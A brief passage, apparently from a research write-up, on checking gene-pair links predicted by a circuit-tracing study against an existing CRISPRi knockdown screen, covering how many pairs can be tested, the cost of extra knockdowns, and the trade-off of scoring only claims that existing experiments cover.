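The edges in the circuit-tracing study gave 975,369 predicted links between pairs of genes. The existing CRISPRi screen had turned down 599 of the relevant genes, which was enough to check 282,250 pairs. A screen measures many genes at once, so the cost of checking the rest depends mainly on how many more genes experimenters have to turn down. The existing screen used roughly 300 cells for each gene it turned down.

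Testers can avoid laboratory costs by scoring only the claims that existing experiments cover, but new discoveries then earn no credit.
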